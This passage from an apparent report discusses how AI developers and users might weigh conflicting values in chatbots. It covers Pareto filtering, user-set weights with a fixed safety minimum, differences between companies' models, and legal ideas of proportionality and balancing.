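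The Pareto filter does not protect against missing values, since dominance on an incomplete list ignores them just as a weighted sum does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that people can do better if the goal refers to the full state of the world or if they can revise it over time. The second remedy is more practical for chatbots. Developers could regularly ask people to read a sample of the discarded answers, where missing values are most likely to show up. Scoring every value would not work, because a filter with 3,307 separate values would hardly ever discard an answer.

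### Who chooses among the rest

Like Hayes and colleagues in the reservoir example, Rame and colleagues object to leaving the tradeoff to engineers. A frontier of models lets other people choose, but it doesn't determine who should. Users are the obvious candidates if the values concern only them. A user who prefers short answers to detailed ones, or jokes to polish, can set the weights herself.

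Harm to others is different because the people who might get hurt have no say in the user's choice, and a user who can ask a model to be 80 percent harmless can also ask it to be 0 percent harmless. Karouzos and Aletras acknowledge this and recommend that developers test the available settings for harmful answers and restrict them where necessary. It would be sensible to set a minimum level of safety that users cannot change and let them choose freely above it. Somebody would still have to choose the minimum, and the filter gives no reason to set it at 8 instead of 6.

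At present, companies mostly decide how their models weigh values, and they decide differently. Zhang and colleagues found that when values conflicted, Claude more often expressed ethical responsibility, Google's Gemini more often expressed emotional depth, and OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency. People who choose a chatbot therefore also choose how it weighs values, usually without knowing it. Asking the public is possible but will not produce a single answer. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier project that asked 1,002 people which principles a model should follow, and different groups gave priority to conflicting values.

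Lawyers have begun to apply proportionality to AI, mainly to people's decisions about it. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) examines how much testing EU regulators may demand from developers of general-purpose models, given that EU measures must be suitable, necessary and balanced. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends that institutions check whether a less intrusive alternative could achieve the benefits of a proposed AI system. Developers who compare models have already assumed that they will use one, but this check could show that none is needed.

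*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) distinguishes case-by-case balancing from *definitional balancing*, in which a court sets a general rule in advance for a type of conflict. Developers face the same choice. A written policy on general overviews of crime settles thousands of requests in advance, and outsiders can read and criticize it. A model that weighs each request afresh can notice unusual circumstances, but its exchange rates between values may vary from one request to the next, making it strict about homework, for example, and lax about fireworks. Necessity suits case-by-case judgment better than balancing does because it involves no exchange rate.
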